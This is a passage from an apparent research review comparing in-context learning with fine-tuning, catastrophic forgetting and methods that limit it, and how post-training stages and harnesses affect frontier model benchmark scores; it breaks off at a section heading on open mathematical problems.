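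These results are compatible with Lampinen and colleagues' findings. Fine-tuning repeats the same strings many times, which helps when the test requires more strings of the same kind. Repetition doesn't help with a reversed fact, because its form differs from that of the training sentence. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with an invented procedure that resembles differentiation and turns b^x into x^b. Prompting did better with only a few examples, but adding more steadily improved fine-tuning while making little difference to prompting.

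Both studies also found that in-context learning is sensitive to unfamiliar tokens. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B did worst in context when the language used tokens that rarely appear in pre-training, even though the grammar was the same. Fine-tuning was much less affected. In-context learning therefore works best when new material is made of familiar parts, which may give it an advantage with ordinary company documents that it doesn't have with artificial languages.

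The models in this study had at most 13 billion weights and no instruction tuning, so larger ones may do better in context. Results also differ between tasks. On a natural-language dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised better beyond its training distribution, as Mosbach and colleagues (2023) had reported. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that some models had already seen that dataset.

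### Recognising a task or learning a rule

Researchers have two main explanations of what examples in a prompt do. They may help the model recognise a familiar task, or they may let it work out a new rule. Chlon and Huang point out that examples with random labels can still help. This fits the first explanation, because such examples show the format of the task but not how to solve it.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, studied recognition in a small model. A prompt might list Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, then name the Parthenon. To answer "Greece", the model has to infer from the list that it should give a country, and then recall the right one. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on invented text about 256 subjects, each with eight kinds of attribute. It learned to recall the facts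 in sentences like those in its training data, but scored nearly zero on list prompts.

After fine-tuning on lists that covered half the subjects, the model could also use lists about the other half. It had learned to infer from the examples which fact the prompt called for, without learning any new facts about those subjects. As the number of examples grew, its internal representations of the different kinds of attribute became more distinct. Real pre-training data contain many lists, so large models may pick up this ability without separate fine-tuning.

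Other evidence suggests that models can learn a rule in context. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showing that in-context learning can approximate gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights in training, when that is the best way to solve the task. In the tests with artificial languages, the grammars were new to the models, yet the models became better at telling valid strings from invalid ones as they were given more examples. They may have relied on a general ability to find repeated patterns, learned in pre-training, but the rules they applied were new.

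Combining rules from separate examples is harder. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* tested 12 open models on nine tasks that each combine two simpler ones. In one task, an asterisk before two words means the model should replace them with their opposites, and a hash sign after them means it should swap their order. With both symbols, "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor".

Accuracy improved with more examples of the combined task but usually fell with more examples of the separate operations. Going from 2 to 30 examples of each operation reduced Llama-13B's average accuracy by 7.5%. The models often matched a query to examples that shared one of its symbols, then performed only the operation those examples showed. Yuan and colleagues' model made the same mistake after fine-tuning on single functions.

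The paper's attempted fix was to label each example with the step it illustrates and mark the missing steps with question marks. The table gives average accuracy for three of the larger models.

| Model | Answers only | With intermediate steps | With labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

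The newest of these models gained 15 points from ordinary intermediate steps, and labels added no further gain. The failure therefore looks more like a weakness of older models than a lasting limit of in-context learning, although the paper didn't test the leading commercial models.

A theoretical result in the same paper shows why the steps are useful. Suppose that a task has T steps and that each step uses one of H possible operations. An ideal learner that sees only inputs and final answers is guaranteed an error rate of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, after

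(T ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. If it also sees the intermediate results, it can identify every step after

(ln H + ln(T/δ)) / ε₀

examples, where any two operations give different results on more than a share ε₀ of inputs. With 10 steps, 25 operations, δ = 0.05 and both ε and ε₀ at 0.1, the first formula gives 352 examples and the second gives 86. The guarantee applies to an ideal learner, so it doesn't tell us how many examples a language model needs.

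### Translating a language from one grammar book

Tanzer and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can learn to translate a new language from a prompt. They gave models a grammar book of Kalamang, a recently documented language with almost no presence on the web, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. They suggested that models could learn to do this from the book, which would show that a prompt can teach a substantial new skill.

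In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book was responsible by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash its translated sentences and word pairs separately from its grammar explanations. They scored the translations with CHRF++, a 0-to-100 measure of character and word overlap with a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
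|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Grammar explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar sentences for each word in the query | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The book's translated material alone worked as well as the whole book when the model translated into English. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translation into Kalamang, but the gap shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers tidied up the sentences and included word-by-word glosses. A handful of well-chosen sentences did even better, with less than a hundredth of the text.

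The explanations did roughly double the scores achieved with no material. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the Kalamang words in the explanations. Across their prompts, a prompt's coverage of the test vocabulary predicted its translation score, and the explanations added no significant benefit beyond that. This affects how to interpret other results on the same test. *SIEVE* (2026), which studies how to move a prompt's content into the weights, uses a 50,000-token version of the material. According to *Cartridges* (2025), that version includes the complete bilingual word list, so a model could do fairly well on the test by looking up words.

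Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned models on about 1,200 of the book's translated sentences. A small translation model with 1.3 billion weights scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, while Gemini scored 26.6 with the same sentences in its prompt. Gemini did better when translating into English, scoring 33.1 to the small model's 28.6. But when they fine-tuned Gemini, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than it did with the sentences in its prompt. The small model was built for translation, so it may have needed to learn less from the sentences.

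The two methods can also complement each other. A Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 18.5 when translating into Kalamang after fine-tuning alone, and an instruction-tuned version scored 20.3 with the glossed sentences in its prompt. The fine-tuned model reached 28.8 with those sentences in its prompt.

Aycock and colleagues don't rule out that models can learn from books in general. Accuracy at labelling the parts of Kalamang words was highest when the prompt combined the translated sentences with a list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English, about 68,000 tokens long. Adding the list raised accuracy only slightly, from 45.4% to 46.1%. The tests used only 100 Kalamang sentences and models from 2024, and a newer model might make better use of the explanations.

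### New rules in long prompts

More recent benchmarks test learning from prompts across a wider range of material. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 bodies of new material, including the laws of a fictional country, an invented programming language and data from experiments. In the 1,899 tasks, a model has to decide a legal case, write a procedure or find the law that the experimental data follow. The inputs average about 10,400 tokens. When they withheld the material from one model, it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

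With it, ten models solved 17.2% on average. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1% and GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%. These scores are from February 2026 and cover models released in 2025, so they provide a baseline for later models but don't show what those models can do.

The score of 23.7% may understate how well the models learn, because an answer has to meet all of about 17 criteria to pass. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would pass only 24% of tasks. Some criteria concern format, and 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained format errors. But more than half of the failed answers ignored something in the material, and 62% misapplied it. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and human checkers agreed with it on over 90% of a sample of 100. The remaining disagreements could still affect the score noticeably, since fewer than a quarter of answers pass.

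The models were worse at working out rules than at applying them. They solved an average of 11.8% of the tasks that required finding patterns in data or reasoning about a simulated environment, about six points less than in the other categories. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only a little, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

The models seem to struggle more with applying new rules correctly than with finding the relevant passages. Better retrieval should help with finding passages, but *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried 12 methods for retrieving, reorganising or checking the material and found that they improved little on putting all of it in the prompt. A companion benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*, also makes the information harder to find by using messages, scattered notes and activity records instead of organised documents.

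Dou and colleagues point out that the model has to do its own reasoning with the new knowledge in the prompt. A prompt can give a model the rules of a game it has never seen, but the model's existing skill limits how well it can play. The benchmark has no fine-tuned comparison, so it doesn't show whether training on the same material would have taught the rules better.

### Cost, quantity and lasting effects

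Giving a model the same data in context and by fine-tuning helps show whether a difference comes from the method of learning, but it doesn't make the two methods equal in other respects. Ghosh and colleagues note that the amount of computation is hard to match, because fine-tuning needs more during training and prompting needs more with every use. A prompt with the whole Kalamang book contains about 100,000 tokens, so translating 100 sentences separately means processing about 10 million tokens, unless the system stores its computations for the book and reuses them. Fine-tuning the small translation model took an hour on one graphics processor.

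Adding inferences to the training data requires more computation before fine-tuning begins. A model has to read the full dataset 2,200 times, once for each article, to infer what follows from that article given the others. The method starts with the same data as plain fine-tuning but uses far more computation, so its better results don't make it more efficient for material that people will rarely use.

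The amount of material can also determine which method works better. The Llama model that Aycock and colleagues tested couldn't fit the whole Kalamang book in its prompt. Even when the material fits, more of it can make performance worse. Every model that Dou and colleagues tested for this effect solved fewer tasks as the inputs grew longer. Fine-tuning has no comparable limit on the length of its training data, although Chlon and Huang's bounds imply that the weights can hold only a limited amount of information.

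A model keeps what it learns by fine-tuning after the session ends, but changing its weights can damage its other abilities. Chaudhry and colleagues mixed Gemini's original instruction and reasoning data into every fine-tuning run to prevent this, so their comparisons don't measure how much ability a model might lose when a developer trains it on new documents alone.

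## Whether what is learned after pre-training lasts

Fine-tuning changes weights that a model also uses for everything else, so training on something new can make it worse at things it could already do. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The more severe it is, the fewer updates a developer can make before the losses outweigh the gains.

### Why new training damages old skills

Suppose that a model has learned task A and now trains on task B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the weight update as

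θ_new = θ − η ∇L_B(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L_B is the loss (a measure of error) on task B, and η sets the size of the step. Task A doesn't appear in the formula. For a small step, the loss on A changes by about

−η ∇L_A(θ) · ∇L_B(θ)

so it rises whenever the two tasks pull the weights in opposing directions. If the training data contain no examples of A, nothing pulls the weights back.

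Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, measured how much fine-tuning damaged the general abilities of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. They trained it on chemistry questions with answers from GPT-4o and tested it on six general benchmarks before and after.

| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions (the new task) | 32.1 | 66.2 |
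| Following instructions (IFEval) | 74.3 | 35.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 65.8 | 54.8 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 47.9 | 36.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.7 | 64.6 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 62.0 | 55.0 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Average of the six general tests | 65.5 | 53.4 |

The model's chemistry score doubled, but its other scores fell by 12 points on average. More than half of that drop came from instruction following, so the average is a poor measure of how much knowledge the model lost.

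It is also unclear whether forgotten knowledge is gone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes it as destroyed and unrecoverable without retraining. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, caution that a model may still have the knowledge but no longer express it. For example, a model with extra training on code might answer a question about an American president and then continue with program code, which makes the answer hard to extract. Adding examples to the prompt reduced this problem.

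Harmon and colleagues also object to comparing averages, because learning one fact doesn't make up for losing another. They compare answers question by question, count those that go from right to wrong, and subtract the share that lucky guesses would explain. For a test with k options, and accuracy a before training and b after, they put that share at

(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

Suppose that after training, 15% of a model's answers on a four-option test change from right to wrong and 5% change from wrong to right, so accuracy falls 10 points, from 80% to 70%. The formula attributes 2 of the 15 points to lucky guesses and counts the other 13% of questions as forgotten. It assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. If the model guesses at the same questions both times, luck explains about 5 points.

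By this measure, nearly 30 combinations of models and widely used training methods showed mostly low to moderate forgetting. The worst losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics and logic often improved. Larger models tended to forget less. Harmon and colleagues point out that academic experiments usually report much more forgetting. One likely reason is that developers train on broad mixtures of data, while the Qwen model above was trained only on chemistry.

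### Writing documents into the weights

Training a model on a small set of unaltered documents can teach it almost nothing. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. Before and after training, they asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about these texts without showing it the texts. It scored lower after training.

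A method called EntiGraph first expands the books. GPT-4 Turbo lists the people, places and concepts in each document, then takes them two or three at a time and writes about how they are related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for every token of the original. Training on this text, with some general web text mixed in, raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points. Simple paraphrases of the books helped much less.

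The original Llama model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages from the books, so training improved the score by 80% as much as lookup did. The trained model scored 62.6% when it could also look up passages.

EntiGraph adds no facts to the books, and Yang and colleagues explain the gain by treating knowledge, in simplified form, as links between things. If the books link A to B and B to C, a model trained on them learns those two links but not the one from A to C, much like the models that failed to combine two invented facts. The synthetic text includes the missing link. Accuracy can rise only until the text covers everything that follows from the books. Some of the gain may depend on a stronger model writing the text, since GPT-4 answered 86% of the questions with the relevant book in its prompt. But without the books GPT-4 scored only 51.3%, less than the much smaller Llama model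 after training.

Training on new facts can also make a model less truthful. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't already know increases hallucination. When Yang and colleagues asked for longer summaries, a model trained on the original books made more false claims and added little substance. The EntiGraph model's longer summaries covered more of the important points, with only a few more errors.

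In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write better training text for itself. In their system, SEAL, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights reads a passage and lists its implications. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on that list, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The researchers train the original model to write lists more like those that raised the copy's score most.

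| Fine-tuning text | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on SEAL's text worked slightly better than training on GPT-4.1's for single passages, and more than four points better for 200 passages. But the updated model still missed more than half the questions about a passage it had just been trained on. SEAL's own training is also slow, because scoring each list requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. It also requires questions with known answers for every passage, which ordinary documents don't have.

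Question-and-answer pairs can teach a model facts with much less text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues took about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the Qwen model's training data ended, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about five times as long as the articles. After supervised fine-tuning on these pairs, the model answered 80% of new questions fully correctly, compared with 9% after next-token training on the articles. The original model reached 91% when given the right article in its prompt. However, the training questions resembled the test questions, whereas Yang and colleagues didn't write their synthetic text for a particular test.

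### Methods that forget less

Reinforcement learning seems to damage a model's existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry and tool use by both methods, with dozens of settings for each. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well as before on other benchmarks. The models trained by supervised fine-tuning declined much more, especially when the new task was mathematics.

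Forgetting closely followed how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by KL divergence. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image network. The image network was trained to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. If the network already gives 4 a higher probability than 8 for such a picture, training it to answer 4 changes it less than training it to answer 8. Supervised training on the correct labels that required the least change led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

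So the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, which makes rare solutions hard to find but protects old skills. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting from the two methods in publicly released models and grouped the methods together. Those models weren't matched for data or for how much they had learned, so the comparison doesn't refute the controlled result, but it suggests the effect may be smaller in practice.

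On-policy self-distillation tries to get the same protection without a reward. As Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues describe it, each training step works as follows:

1. The model answers a question on its own.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model sees the same question together with an expert's answer, and assigns probabilities to the tokens at each point in the first model's answer.
3. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's.

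The table compares this method with supervised fine-tuning on three tasks. The general average covers the six benchmarks above, on which the original model scored 65.5.

| New task | Original score | Score after SFT | Score after self-distillation | General average after SFT | General average after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
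| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The self-distilled model also kept its lead over the original when both had up to 128 attempts per question, so it gained more than reliability on questions the original could already answer within that many attempts. Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, and it requires a model that learns well from its prompt. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion.

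A similar procedure can move a long prompt into the weights by training the model to answer without a document as a copy of it would with the document in its prompt. On the disaster questions, a model trained this way gave fully correct answers 75% of the time. When the copy also saw the expert's answer, the figure rose to 89%, two points below the original model with the article in its prompt.

Self-distillation can itself harm models that reason at length. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models to imitate copies of themselves that had been shown full mathematics solutions. All five got worse on competition problems. The average score of the smallest fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and that of an Olmo model from 61.2% to 60.4%. A copy that has seen the solution has little need to write "wait" or try another approach,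 so the model learns to do these things less often, even though they still help when it has no solution to work from. The trained models did as well as before, or better, when answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, but did worse when allowed over 30,000.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues raised an Olmo reasoning model's medical score from 31.2% to 43.7% with the same kind of training. Their medical data contained no written reasoning, and Kaur and colleagues found much milder damage when the copy was given only the final answer. The tests also differ, since a medical question may need less backtracking than a competition problem.

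Another approach is replay, which mixes old material into the new training. Outsiders rarely have a model's original training data, but *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model can generate a substitute. The researchers gave a Llama model with 1 billion weights only the marker that begins a document, and it produced text much like its pre-training data. They then fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalizing it for changing its predictions on the generated text. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

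This works only if the model has spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens per weight of mostly English text, and found that it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without this loss. They note that the most compute-efficient pre-training uses 7 to 20 tokens per weight, but that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 because these models are meant to be cheap to run.

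Many developers use small adapters such as LoRA, which add new weights and keep the original ones frozen. Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* compares these adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook. The added weights still affect every answer, so the model's behaviour can change even though its original weights don't. In one of Marek and colleagues' tests, a model trained with LoRA learned less about mathematics and forgot more than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

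### Leaving the weights alone

Developers can avoid forgetting in the weights by storing new information outside them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the common methods. Chatbots summarise past conversations into a profile and load it when the next one starts. Coding agents read a file of project instructions at the start of each session, and when a long job fills the context window, they replace the full record with a summary of a few thousand tokens. A newer method, context folding, trains the agent to do a subtask separately and keep only a short account of the result, which cuts the text it must hold at once by a factor of ten.

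Long context windows reduce the need for summaries. A window of 1 million tokens holds about half an hour of computer use, recorded as two screenshots a second. Ten billion tokens would hold eight months of continuous recording, or nearly 700 eight-hour days. Around the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were growing by a factor of 30 a year. At that rate, they would grow from 1 million to 10 billion tokens in about 2.7 years. If text is enough to capture what someone reads and thinks at work, a year of work fits into about 35 million tokens.

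The largest context windows haven't grown as steadily. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted about 2 million tokens, and the later Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1 million. Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but didn't release it because of the cost. In a standard transformer, the attention computation for reading a prompt grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much computation. Longer tasks also slow research, because developers must wait for each run to finish to learn whether a new method works.

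Models also use long records badly. In Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business, some models strayed from the task and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Epoch AI says models can give too much weight to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so users often start a new one. Saved notes would carry such mistakes into later sessions. Notes also leave out much of what people learn by doing a job, because it is hard to put into words.

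Even learning in context can involve forgetting. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which Google researchers had a Llama model learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang from its prompt, one after the other. The model lost much of its ability in the first language once it was given the second. The researchers then replaced part of the model with blocks of weights that keep changing during use, some quickly and some slowly, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. With three levels of these blocks, it did almost as well as a model that had learned only one language. Bing Liu, a specialist in continual learning at the University of Illinois Chicago, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". It would also be expensive to offer to the public, because each user would need a separate set of changing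 weights.

### Facts, skills and practice over many updates

Several independent experiments have found that a single update can store facts durably, but retaining them through a series of updates is much harder. When Zweiger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports a steeper loss over four updates of 500 facts each. The model recalled 50.9% of the first set right after learning it, then 33.5%, 19.9% and 15.7% after the second, third and fourth sets. The method confines each weight to a narrow range so that the published model file never changes. The experiment did not include a version without this constraint, so ordinary fine-tuning might retain more or less.

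Skills have lasted better, though over equally short sequences. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, but with supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in robot-control models that learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, with no special protection for the earlier tasks. One explanation it offers is that a large pre-trained model's weights can change in many directions with hardly any effect on what the model already knows. These results cover only a handful of tasks, far fewer than the thousands over which an employee builds up skills.

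There is much less evidence that a model can keep improving through its own practice. Reinforcement learning improves a model over many rounds, but developers choose the problems and supply the checks. SEAL comes closer because the model learns to teach itself, but most of its gain came in the first two rounds. Liu argues that human-like learning would require a system to gather its own training data from new experience and work out what problem it is trying to solve, without overwriting what it knows. A direct test would give a model a long series of related jobs and measure whether it does the hundredth better than the tenth, and whether it can still do the first.

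## What deployed frontier systems show

Most of the experiments described so far used small models and short training runs. Commercial developers train much larger models for much longer, but seldom publish what each stage of training contributed. Their systems are good evidence of what the whole process can produce, but only occasionally show what post-training added.

### Scores after each stage

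DeepSeek made one of the cleanest comparisons in January 2025, using a base model with 671 billion parameters. It applied reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only correct answers and a required format. Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reached 86.7% without further training when DeepSeek sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one.

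The gain of 55 points is about six times what Zhang and colleagues got from a 4-billion-weight model on similar problems. But it is a gain in pass@1, which doesn't show whether the base model could already solve the same problems occasionally. If the base model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would solve 97% of them at least once in 20 attempts. Its real success rates must have varied across problems, and the average doesn't show how many were zero.

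R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek fixed this in its finished model, R1, which added supervised fine-tuning and scored 79.8%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that encouraging the model to use one language lowered its performance, so DeepSeek gave up some performance to make the reasoning readable.

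The Olmo models provide the best public record of the stages before post-training. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 after pre-training, after mid-training and after a further stage that taught it to handle long documents. *How2Everything* (2026) scored an earlier, smaller Olmo model on writing how-to instructions.

| Model | Stage added | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek base model | Reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 71.0% |
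| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | Mid-training | Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | Mid-training | Code | 19.8 | 31.9 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | Mid-training | Multiple choice outside science | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | Long documents | Mathematics | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | Mid-training | How-to instructions | 1.59 | 6.39 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | Post-training | How-to instructions | 6.39 | 5.96 |

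Olmo 3's mid-training used about 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of what the model had been trained on by then, and raised its mathematics score by 36 points. The measured effect of post-training therefore depends heavily on which checkpoint a researcher treats as the base model.

Outsiders can extend the comparison because the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 also has public checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RLVR. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which used these checkpoints, warns that base models tend to be unstable when they answer questions directly, so it put three worked examples in the base model's prompt.

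### How gains grow with reinforcement learning compute

Two checkpoints show how much a model gained but not whether more training would have helped further. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measured performance throughout training and fitted an S-shaped curve to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the curve as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

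where R(C) is the share of correct answers after compute C, R₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling. B sets how steeply the curve rises. When C equals C_mid, the fraction is half of A − R₀, so C_mid is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain.

Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested each model on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as its training problems, generating 16 answers to each problem. The ceiling is therefore a limit on average accuracy on familiar kinds of problem, not on pass@k, and it provides little evidence about transfer.

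*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most research groups can afford. Several other teams have instead fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin log(C / C_ref)

Here R₀ is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. Both formulas fit the existing data almost perfectly. In mathematics, they also reliably predicted results at up to about twice the compute used for fitting. Predictions for coding and planning varied more.

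But the two formulas can agree over a small range of compute and still predict very different scores beyond it. Suppose that a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. On the curve, it scores 33.3% at half of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, and 46.7% at twice C_mid. A straight line that gains 6.7 points per doubling fits all three scores. At 16 times C_mid, the line predicts 66.7%, while the curve gives 57.6% and is nearly flat. So we can't conclude from a forecast that holds for one more doubling whether reinforcement learning is approaching a ceiling.

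### What changed between model generations

OpenAI's GPT-5 looks at first like strong evidence that post-training adds capability. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling post-training. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the trend.

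The estimate covers only the final run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Those experiments could have improved the pre-training data and methods as well as the post-training. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, so it didn't see GPT-5 as a lasting move away from large training runs.

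OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, and credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Without the base model's score under the same conditions, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed. The data, the tools and the amount of computation per answer also change from one model to the next. A score this close to the maximum leaves little room to measure further gains.

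### One model, two scores on the same day

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 isolate the effect of the harness, not of post-training. A harness is the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses.

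The Standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
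| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. When both columns use the "high" setting, the gap is 45 points. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

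OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each turn from only its past moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

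The weights were the same in both cases. The model learns a game's rules while playing, which is in-context learning, and it plays much better when it can keep what it has worked out. A low score in the Standard harness can therefore come from lost context as well as weak reasoning.

Context management doesn't fully explain Astra's results. With the same two features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, far below Astra, although the two scores come from different sets of games. The official scores in the Standard harness are comparable, and there Astra reached 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, so the newer model itself had improved a great deal. The benefit of context also depends partly on training, because OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning in view and they have had less practice under the Standard harness's conditions.

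Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% using Strands' own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Independent testers would need to confirm the higher score before it could be strong evidence, particularly because a harness can supply useful strategies or tools as well as memory.

Astra's play is also better evidence of how well models learn new rules in context than the low CL-bench scores of models from 2025. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It invented a compact notation for each game's objects and controls and used it to plan. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

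### Solutions to open mathematical problems

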